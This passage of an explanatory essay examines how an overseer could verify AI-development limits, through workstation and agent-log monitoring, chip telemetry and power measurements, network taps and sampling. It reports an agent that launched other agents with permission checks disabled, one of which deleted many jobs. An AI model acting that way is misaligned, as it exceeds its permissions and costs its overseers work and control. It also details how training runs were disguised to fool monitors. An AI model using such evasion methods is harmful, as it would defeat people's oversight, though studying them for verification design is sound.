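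Complete logging is hard in practice, though. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster, and the agent started several others with their permission checks off. One of those deleted a large number of jobs, which staff discovered because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

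In a separate failure, involving contractors' chats rather than agents, a single setting turned off both the company's biological-weapons filters and the log of what they would have flagged for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reviewers could find the missing flags only by going back to the raw transcripts. This was an accident, but a company trying to deceive an overseer could do the same thing on purpose.

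On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

Monitoring agents is easier than monitoring people in most respects, but today's systems look for different behavior than an overseer would. Anthropic's monitors search for agents that deceive users, sabotage work or take dangerous actions, whereas an agent doing forbidden research would usually be doing what its user asked. The logs would contain the evidence, but the overseer would have to write new instructions for the models that read them and would face all the problems of defining restricted research.

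Agent logs also contain a lot about people, such as a researcher's half-formed idea or a complaint about a manager typed into a prompt. Reading the logs may be less intrusive than taking screenshots, but it is still employee monitoring. The logs also belong to the company, so the same trust problem arises, although an overseer would need to check a limited number of servers instead of thousands of laptops. Protected computing on AI chips may eventually help with the trust problem.

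Outsiders have already had some access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, non-public information about how they monitor their internal agents. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Anthropic later agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate the incidents in which its models reached the internet. Both arrangements were voluntary, but they show that an outside body can review this kind of record without installing software on anyone's laptop.

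### The burden for 5,000 machines

A reasonable estimate can start from the draft treaty's figure of about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, assuming one workstation each.

The volume of data would be modest. *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (2026) measured 2.17 MB of security logs in a day from one Windows test machine. *Defining a Metric Space of Host Logs and Operational Use Cases* (2018) found an average of about 6 MB a day across 12 machines at a real organisation. At those rates, 5,000 machines would produce 11 to 30 GB a day. Developers launch many more programs than most office workers, so if we assume ten times the higher figure, the total would be 300 GB a day. According to the interviews in *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018), security teams typically collect between 1 GB and 1 TB a day and keep it for about three months.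 Keeping 300 GB a day for 100 days would take 30 TB.

Screenshots would generate more data than all the other logs together. Assuming one 200 KB image a minute for eight hours, 5,000 machines would produce 2.4 million images, or 480 GB, a day.

Suppose the software costs $100 a year per machine, and processing and storing the logs costs $3 per gigabyte. The software would then cost $500,000 a year and the logs, excluding screenshots, about $330,000.

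Human review is the uncertain part of the estimate, because it depends on how many alerts there are and how long each one takes. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of ordinary agent traffic, according to its April figures. If a workstation monitor flagged the same share and checked 100 actions per developer per day, it would produce one alert per machine per day, or 5,000 a day in total. A better monitor might produce a tenth of that.

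The time per alert is harder to estimate. *Are we there yet?* (2023), a study of security tools, asked industry respondents how many alarms an analyst can investigate in an eight-hour day and offered options from fewer than 100 to more than 250. The options show only what the researchers considered plausible, but 100 a day would mean about five minutes each. Five minutes may be enough to recognise malware. Deciding whether an unfamiliar change to training code is restricted research would take longer, so the table also gives figures for an hour per alert. The last row assumes that an AI filter first removes 95% of alerts, as Anthropic's own filter did for one of its monitors. Each analyst costs an assumed $150,000 a year.

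| Review per alert | 500 alerts a day | 5,000 alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 analysts, $0.75 million | 50 analysts, $7.5 million |
| 1 hour | 63 analysts, $9.4 million | 625 analysts, $94 million |
| 1 hour, after an AI filter | 3 analysts, $0.5 million | 31 analysts, $4.7 million |

With the filter, monitoring would cost roughly $1.3 million to $5.5 million a year, including software and logs, or about $260 to $1,100 per machine. By August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, so monitoring one machine for a year would cost less than two days of that use. Without the filter, the worst case is about $19,000 per machine, or around six weeks of that use. These figures exclude the overseer's own inspectors, the cost of running the AI filter and the time developers would spend answering questions.

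The weakest assumption concerns the filter. Anthropic's monitors flagged two incidents in which a model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs, but its filter then dropped both, probably because it focused on other risks. A filter for forbidden research would also drop some real violations, and nobody knows how many.

Finding the analysts might be harder than paying them. Someone who can tell within an hour whether a change to training code is restricted research could probably get a job at one of the companies under review, and many people with that skill already work there.

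## How well do chip measurements reveal hidden training?

Monitoring the chips in a data centre would avoid much of that expert judgement, because the overseer would only need to determine whether a chip is training a model. The most thorough public attempt to do this is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Robi Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on telling training from inference, and Sabiha Tajdari is at the University of Virginia. They built a monitor that uses only the telemetry an Nvidia chip already reports, then tried to fool it over five rounds.

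### Nine readings a second

The monitor takes nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and how much data enters and leaves the chip over its link to the rest of the computer. Taking them doesn't measurably slow the job, and none of them shows the model, the data or the code.

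Training affects these readings because it involves more work than inference. Inference needs only a forward pass, which turns the input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's parameters should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as only reading it. Each training step ends with an update to the parameters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current in a chip's power cable and found that this update was the most recognisable part of the step. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the chip's power draw briefly dips.

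A snapshot of a chip's activity is not enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 kinds of non-training work on one H100, mostly inference, and 101 of them had the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training. To capture patterns over time, their monitor splits the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 statistics for each, such as how regularly the power draw repeats and whether it rises and falls with memory use. A random forest then classifies each window by a vote among 400 decision trees. The version meant for real use classifies whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, whether that work is training.

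### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to make the training look like something else.

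In each round, the researchers designed disguises to exploit the current monitor's weaknesses, measured how often it still detected training, and retrained it on the new examples. To test how a monitor would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they also retrained it on everything except that disguise.

| Round | Broad type of disguise | Caught by the previous monitor | Caught after retraining without that disguise |
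|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making the chip look less busy | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises, including some across several chips | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the monitor's workings | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the monitor had trained on a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Over the whole collection, it classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly and caught 98.9% of those from training runs, with a false positive rate of 3.06%. These rates are for single windows, so they don't directly give the chance of catching a whole run.

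The monitor's mean accuracy was 95.2% on disguises it had not been trained on, or 92.2% including the round in which the evader could study the classifier. Both averages weight every family of disguise equally, but a real evader would choose whichever worked best. Five of the 20 families reduced the monitor's accuracy below 90%, and the most effective reduced it to 43%.

The last column of the table also somewhat overstates detection, since the monitor had seen other disguises from the same round. An evader who invents a new type of disguise would face a monitor more like the previous one, which in two of the rounds caught as little as 6% of some disguises.

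Detection looks more promising for large runs. In the tests on machines with several chips, the monitor caught at least 99.6% of training, even when it hadn't seen the disguise before. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, which gives the monitor more to detect. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, particularly at that scale. They call the fifth round a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. But an overseer might not be able to keep the classifier secret. Aguirre's plan would let anyone inspect the monitoring software, and if that included the classifier, every evader would know as much as the one in round five.

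The largest machine in the experiments had eight chips and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters, while frontier developers use far more chips and often larger models. Rahman and Tajdari did not test chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, or evaders who write their own low-level chip code. They also ran a narrower mix of ordinary work than a real data centre does, with no inference service shared by many users, for example. That could affect the false positive rate, because a monitor might misclassify unfamiliar work as training.

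### Moving the monitor to another chip

A monitor trained on one model of data-centre chip was consistently more than 90% accurate on other data-centre chips. Monitors trained on a consumer graphics card often classified fewer than half of the data-centre windows correctly. Monitors trained on eight chip models and tested on the ninth were at least 99.4% accurate in every case. So an overseer would need sample readings from a range of data-centre chips and couldn't develop the monitor cheaply on gaming computers.

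The graphics card in a developer's desktop provides the same telemetry. A monitor trained and tested on the laptop chip was 95% accurate. But the telemetry would show only that the card was training something, not what notes, messages or code were on the computer, so it can't replace the workstation monitoring described earlier. A company that allows small experiments on desktops would also get an alarm for each one.

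### The tenant and the operator

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader, and the distinction between them matters more than most of the accuracy figures.

A cloud tenant rents chips from a provider and chooses which programs to run, but doesn't control the operating system or the hardware, so the provider can take the readings itself. The results apply fairly directly to cloud tenants, although a tenant could also split a training run across providers, and each provider would then need to recognise its own part.

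The operator of a data centre controls all of its software, so the overseer sees only the readings that this software passes on. The operator could turn the readings off, invent them, or send a recording of permitted work, and retraining the classifier would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold for an operator only if it can't disable or forge the readings, and that software alone can't guarantee this. They assume hardware that protects the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log of its own use.

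The same problem arises when a company controls the monitoring software on its employees' laptops. A treaty would mostly concern operators, including governments, and nobody can yet deploy the 98.2%-accurate system for that purpose.

### How many alarms would be right

Most alarms could be false even if the readings are trustworthy. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are covert training, and judges each job once using the rates above. This is a simplification, because those rates are for 30-second windows rather than whole jobs.

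The monitor would catch 98.9% of the 100 training jobs, or about 99. It would also flag 3.06% of the 9,900 innocent jobs, or about 303. That makes 402 alarms, of which about one in four would be right. In general, if p is the proportion of jobs that are training:

share of alarms that are right = 0.989p / (0.989p + 0.0306(1 − p))

This share was 97.4% in the study, mainly because about 62% of its runs were training. It would be much lower if an overseer used the same monitor to look for rare violations.

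| 10,000 jobs | Training jobs caught | Innocent jobs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 are training | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 are training | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 are training | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 are training | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 100 are training, and a second check has independent errors | 98 | 9 | 91% |
| 100 are training, and half of the false alarms always recur | 98 | 156 | 39% |
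| 100 are training in the hardest disguise | 43 | 303 | 12% |

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Running the same monitor on the next 30 seconds probably wouldn't meet that condition, because a job that resembles training now will usually still resemble it half a minute later. The 39% row assumes that half of the wrongly flagged jobs would be flagged every time. A different kind of evidence, such as the job scheduler's records, would make a better second check.

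Requiring two alarms also lets more violations through. If the monitor catches the hardest disguise 43% of the time and the two checks are independent, only 18 of the 100 covert jobs would set off both alarms.

Continuous monitoring requires some rule for combining results across windows. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a 3.06% false positive rate a chip doing only permitted work would produce about 88 false flags a day. The monitor outputs a probability of training for each window, so the overseer can also adjust its sensitivity. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms, and that a cloud provider would set a higher threshold to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

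### Measuring from outside the chip

An overseer who doesn't trust the chip's telemetry could measure electricity use with its own equipment. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version of this with one desktop computer and a smart plug. For ordinary jobs, the chip's reported power closely followed the smart plug's reading. Several disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, which used extra power that the smart plug measured but the chip's telemetry did not.

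Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and sampled it ten million times a second. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, 680 of them of disguised training. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it hadn't seen. They tried four disguises, and the classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having trained on them. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, and adding a rule to detect the dip in current during the parameter update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28–69%.

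The operator's software can't alter what the probe reads, which removes the biggest weakness of chip telemetry. But someone has to install the probe, protect it from tampering and probably stay on site. The study also covered only one chip.

A single meter on a building's electricity supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging data, typically about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at that rate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that tracks this cycle even when its speed changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

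They then tried eight disguises, and only one defeated the software on five-minute observations, hiding training in up to 73% of them. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87% of the runs using that disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. At those daily rates, if 100 of 10,000 runs were covert, the overseer would catch 87 and wrongly flag about ten others, so about nine in ten alarms would be correct. In small-scale training experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

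These results are the most encouraging for catching a large training run, but also the least tested, because all of the power data came from a model of a data centre. The meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger it.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A monitor that detected training would trigger constantly at a frontier company, because the company trains models openly. The overseer would be more interested in whether each chip is doing the work the company declared.

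Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach with a current probe on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of that work, so the monitor needed no examples of forbidden training. It raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive time windows looked unlike the declared work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the low false-alarm rate is less impressive than it sounds. For text generation alone, a rate of six false alarms an hour is still consistent with the data.

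An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The method also depends on the recordings of declared work. If they omit one type of work, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip does that work, so the overseer notices. Other mistakes are harder to notice. With one flawed set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to work perfectly. An operator who could tamper with the recordings might cause the same failure deliberately. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. Such a test would have exposed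 the flawed recordings, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the windows of undisguised training, but a test with obvious training won't expose every fault.

The experiment used one small model and three kinds of work. A company's researchers run many different experiments and change them constantly, and the recordings would have to include each new kind of work. Kimpson didn't test how quickly that burden would grow.

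### More detail, or less trust

Other methods collect much more detail. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses counters that record the chip's activity during each small piece of a calculation. According to the code published with the paper (sept-usc, *Wave*), the method checks whether a company's deployed model is larger or smaller than claimed. This could reveal a company that declares a small model and runs a large one, but it doesn't distinguish training from inference.

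Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's extra running time at 1,200–5,300%, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Wave relies on a tool for debugging chip code, and that tool isn't designed to run continuously. An overseer might use Wave for spot checks, but no company could keep it running across its whole data centre.

Monfared and colleagues took the opposite approach and assumed that both the computer and the chip might be lying. Their overseer sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A chip that is secretly busy answers more slowly. They built four kinds of puzzle, which test different parts of the chip:

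- searching for a number that meets a given condition, which occupies many processing units and a lot of memory
- a long chain of calculations that the chip has to do in order
- multiplying large matrices, which uses the same circuits as most AI work
- answering questions about a large block of random data that is supposed to stay in the chip's fast memory

In a test on an H100, the memory puzzle's data took up 60 GB. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's ordinary memory instead of the chip's, a delay that is easy to detect. The puzzle barely slowed other work on the chip, but it took up a lot of memory. The other three methods ran continuously, used noticeably more power and slowed ordinary AI work.

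All four show how busy a chip is, but not what it is doing. The AI jobs that slowed the puzzles were mostly or entirely inference, so a slow answer isn't evidence of training. The puzzles would be most useful for checking a chip that its owner has declared idle. Monfared and colleagues did not measure false positive or false negative rates, so a calculation like the one above isn't yet possible for their method.

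### Measuring the amount of computing

The draft treaty's FLOP limits depend on the size of a run as well as whether it is training, and power readings are much worse at measuring size than at identifying training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a chip could do without using more energy than its declared work might plausibly need.

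The energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive operation measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, depending on the number format and the values involved. The overseer therefore has to allow for the declared work using a lot of energy. If it actually used little, the operator could use the difference for undeclared work.

In the worst case, an overseer with only power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a format that the chip processes faster. This is a theoretical upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest extra conditions, which include letting the overseer re-run the declared work and observe the chip's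 operating state. To re-run the work, the overseer needs the company's code and data, or some protected way of using them.

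## Can rules be checked without exposing code, data and weights?

A protected check of the company's code and data would let an overseer learn whether the company had kept a rule, and very little else. Ideally, the overseer would receive only a result such as "pass", while the code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns during training) stayed on the company's premises. Researchers have proposed several ways to come close to this for AI chips in data centres.

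Most of the proposals start with a commitment, in which the developer computes a hash of a file and gives the overseer only the hash. This is the same kind of fingerprint that a laptop uses in measured start-up. The overseer can't reconstruct the file from the hash, but if the developer later produces the file, the overseer can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. The developer therefore has to settle its account of what it did before it knows which parts the overseer will check.

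### Logging the weights

Much of the later work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a four-step scheme.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a training record containing the data in order, the settings and saved versions of the model along the way. It gives the overseer hashes of these.
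3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer supplies the real files to a small, sealed cluster that both sides trust. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of training and checks that each ends roughly where the record says it should. It then tests the record against the rule, such as a limit on FLOP or a ban on certain data.

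The overseer learns the number of chips the developer owns, some hashes, and whether the tests passed. Shavit assumes that a developer will cheat only if it can still look honest, so refusing an inspection would count against it.

Smaller training runs take far more inspections to catch. Suppose the limit is about 10^25 FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model with twice that much compute. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting it within 30 days if they examined about 770 chips a year. For 10 million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. But for the developer with 100,000 H100s, the same formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year if the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling. At 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring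 begins, it gives about 760,000, or more than seven a year for every chip.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to rule out a forged training record. Researchers have defeated earlier versions of the replay test, and a developer hiding a forbidden run has advantages over them. It knows the true record and might use more computing on the forgery than on the training. Making the developer commit to its data and settings before training would help, because at that point the developer can't know which weights the chip will log. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces much of its own training data during training.

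The replay itself looks more manageable. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for customers to check a provider's work on a model. The method splits training into blocks, recomputes some of them inside protected hardware and allows for small rounding differences. The blocks are independent, so many machines can share the checking.

### A guard beside the chip

Shavit's scheme relies on the AI chip's own firmware to report truthfully. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes giving this job to a separate guarantee processor with an open-source design, which would monitor the chip and check its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would reveal tampering with the equipment or permanently disable the chip if someone attempted it.

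In the strongest version, data going in and out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, perhaps because the processor replaces the network card. It could then count the FLOP in a run spread over many chips and report only whether the total was under the limit. The overseer would learn almost nothing else, but the processor would have access to everything. The developer would therefore need to be sure that it had no back door, which is why the design is open.

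The parties could update the rules only with approval from stakeholders they had named in advance. The device could also stop a chip from running a forbidden job. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects countries that import chips to resist this kind of remote control because it would give so much power to the few countries that make chips.

Petrie and Aarne wanted these devices ready by 2027, in time for the largest data-centre projects. They estimated that new chips with built-in guards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer started work. Retrofitting would be faster, but the guards would be easier to detach. Ansari still classes the idea as needing research and development, and notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all the data through a guard would slow a chip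 down.

### Network taps and a sealed room

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, assumes that rival states won't trust the same advanced chip. Past work supports this assumption. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering the layout, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

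The draft therefore leaves the AI chips untrusted and watches the cables.

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips and send out only hashes of it. The developer recomputes every hash, so the overseer's tap can't smuggle out anything else.
2. The developer keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, with a list of what each part was for.
3. At any later time, the overseer picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to put the matching data into a sealed room in its own data centre.
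4. At least three computers in the room re-run the declared work. The developer trusts one of them, the overseer trusts another, and the third belongs to a third party.
5. If all three agree, a minimal result leaves the room on a line that both sides can watch. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The overseer sees hashes and results. A malicious computer in the room could still leak one bit of information each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

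The computers in the room can run any program the parties approve, so the design is more flexible than a FLOP counter. Cankaya cites a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This auditor could apply a vague rule about restricted research without showing anyone the code, but someone would still have to write the rule.

The assumptions are demanding. Exact replay requires records of the chip model, weights, software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Guards and cameras must protect the equipment continuously, and the building needs shielding so that data can't leave by radio or along power lines. For the AI servers, Cankaya would accept leaks below a few kilobits per second. The sealed room needs much stricter protection because the overseer's computer handles the developer's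 weights there.

Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, and Deutsche Börse has 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt, but nobody has built the whole verification system. Training is harder to cover than inference because the chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data with one another, and a tap on the outside connection would miss most of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway at that connection, between a data centre's clusters and the internet. The design is schematic, and some other method would have to check the raw evidence it produces.

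### How many checks are enough

Random sampling keeps these designs affordable. Suppose a developer has logged a million segments of work and 1% of the entries are false. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest entry, so the chance that 300 checks all do is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The overseer therefore finds at least one false entry about 95% of the time. In general:

chance of finding a false entry = 1 − (1 − p)^n

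where p is the share of false entries and n is the number of checks. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 checks would work as well on a billion entries.

| Checks | 1% of entries false | 0.1% of entries false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

One per cent of a large company's computing is still a lot. In a fleet of 200,000 H100s, it equals 2,000 chips, which at 40% use could pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. To be 95% sure that less than 16 chips' worth of the log was false, the overseer would need about 37,000 checks without a failure.

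The formula also assumes that checking a false entry always exposes it. If half of the forgeries could pass a check, the overseer would need about 600 checks instead of 300. If all of them could, no number of checks would help, so making entries hard to forge matters more than increasing the sample size.

Honest mistakes can also lead to false accusations. If one honest entry in a thousand fails to reproduce because of a hardware fault or missing setting, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a failed check and decide whether the cause was error or cheating.

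### Proofs without a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a calculation gave a certain answer without revealing its private inputs. A developer could prove that its secret model produced a particular output, and the overseer could check the proof on its own computer. This would replace the sealed room and the three computers, but the taps would still have to capture the evidence.

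The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. Cankaya uses a 2024 result in which one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Normal processing takes a tiny fraction of that time. But if only a sample of requests is checked, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none of a day's proofs failed, an inspector could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the logged requests broke the rules. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips, if proving time keeps growing with the square root of model size.

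Those figures are for inference. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to check outsourced training, reports that proof systems are still too costly and hard to deploy at scale for training large models. Standard systems also require the developer to publish the model's architecture. The proofs use whole numbers, whereas AI chips round decimals in ways that depend on the order of the calculation. To match a chip's output exactly, a proof would have to imitate that rounding, a problem nobody has yet solved.

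### Work that nobody logged

An overseer can only sample entries that are in the log. If a developer leaves its forbidden training out, every entry can be true, and the overseer could check them all without finding the violation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the overseer's task into checking four claims: (1) the declared work is what the developer said it was, (2) that work obeys the rules, (3) the known data centres have done no large undeclared work, and (4) there are no large hidden clusters. Recomputation checks the first claim, and tests on the real files check the second.

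Checking the third claim requires accounting for all the chips' time. Shavit relies on the firmware, which logs weights whatever job the chip is doing. Power meters can help, but on their own they could miss too much hidden work. Cankaya suggests occasionally filling a machine's memory with random data and querying the contents, which would leave no room for a hidden model. This would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if it included their solid-state drives.

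Finding hidden clusters requires inspections, intelligence work or a registry of chips. Shavit thought a registry was feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues grouped the available methods into six layers. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify all four claims, so using several would provide backups.

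| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own work and sign the records | Most detail about what the chips did | Flaws may be impossible to repair, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Fits existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
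| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices measure the total work, and trusted computers re-run samples | Fits existing chips | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready now | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Staff interviews | Overseers question employees and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
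| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Needs no cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers that depend on people could start soonest. OpenAI credited 287 people in its GPT-4 paper and Google credited 1,254 in its Gemini paper, so a large secret project would have many potential witnesses. That number could fall as AI agents take over the work. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

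The six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Smaller projects were deliberately excluded, partly because checking them would intrude on ordinary computer users. Even used together, the layers might therefore miss the eight-chip experiments that produce many new algorithms.

### How soon any of it could be ready

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-point scale, and gave some of them different ratings for different versions. These are the main examples.

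| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, classifying the jobs of cooperative customers, rough power monitoring, on-site inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, locating chips by signal delay, attestation with existing commercial hardware |
| Needs research and development | FLOP counters on chips, proof of training, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, remote off-switches |
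| Speculative | Requiring several governments' cryptographic approval before a training run can start |

Physical inspection is the only method of confirming a developer's claims that is ready now, and it probably protects secrets least because it puts outsiders in the building. The list of methods has no separate entry for network taps, which matters when comparing timelines. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, largely because they expect equipment outside the chip to be much quicker to deploy.

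| Source | What it would take to deploy | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari | FLOP counters and similar functions on new chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to spread |
| Petrie and Aarne | Guarantee processors built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Harack and colleagues | New functions on chips | Several years |
| Harack and colleagues | Devices outside the chips | Perhaps as little as several months |
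| Harack and colleagues | Checkable rules for computing in data centres | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort |

The estimate of several months seems too short for a complete system. It covers designing, building and installing the devices, but Baker and colleagues say that showing from the captured data that a cluster did only its declared work is still an unsolved problem. Five years seems more realistic, though Harack and colleagues say even that depends on governments wanting it. A cap on computing could remove the need for broader surveillance, but probably for less than a decade, and five to eight years of development would use up much of that time.

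### When attackers can handle the hardware

The main objection to trusting protected hardware is that people have repeatedly broken it. In late 2025, academic researchers reported physical attacks that defeated the protected modes of widely used server processors. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected hardware technologies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's trusted platform module, the type of chip laptops use for remote attestation. A developer has a better opportunity than these attackers, because it owns the machines and can work on them for as long as it likes.

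Ansari replies that the hardware only has to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections. A government laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors who examined a random sample would probably notice. The reply is weaker for attacks that leave no mark. Ansari also describes attackers using equipment anyone can buy to extract secrets from a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions. A developer that stole a signing key this way might forge reports from an undamaged chip. A back door added at the factory would be even harder to find, since every chip in the sample would have it.

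Another reply is to guard the machines, which Cankaya considers unavoidable for the foreseeable future. Guards protect the hardware only while they are present, and both sides have to accept them. Cankaya also recommends that researchers largely give up on making chips that rival states can both trust, and instead rely on simple devices and computers that check one another. Those devices can also have flaws, but an overseer can replace a cheap network tap far more easily than a few million AI chips.

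How much the objection matters depends on the developer. A company facing a domestic regulator would mostly try to get around the software, according to Ansari, and current security techniques can in principle deal with that. Because the company would also risk prosecution, protected hardware plus occasional inspections might be enough. Protected chips alone would not be enough between rival governments.

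### What carries over to a workstation

Very little of this would work on an ordinary laptop, and the designers mostly didn't intend it to. Shavit excluded personal computers because policing how people use them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

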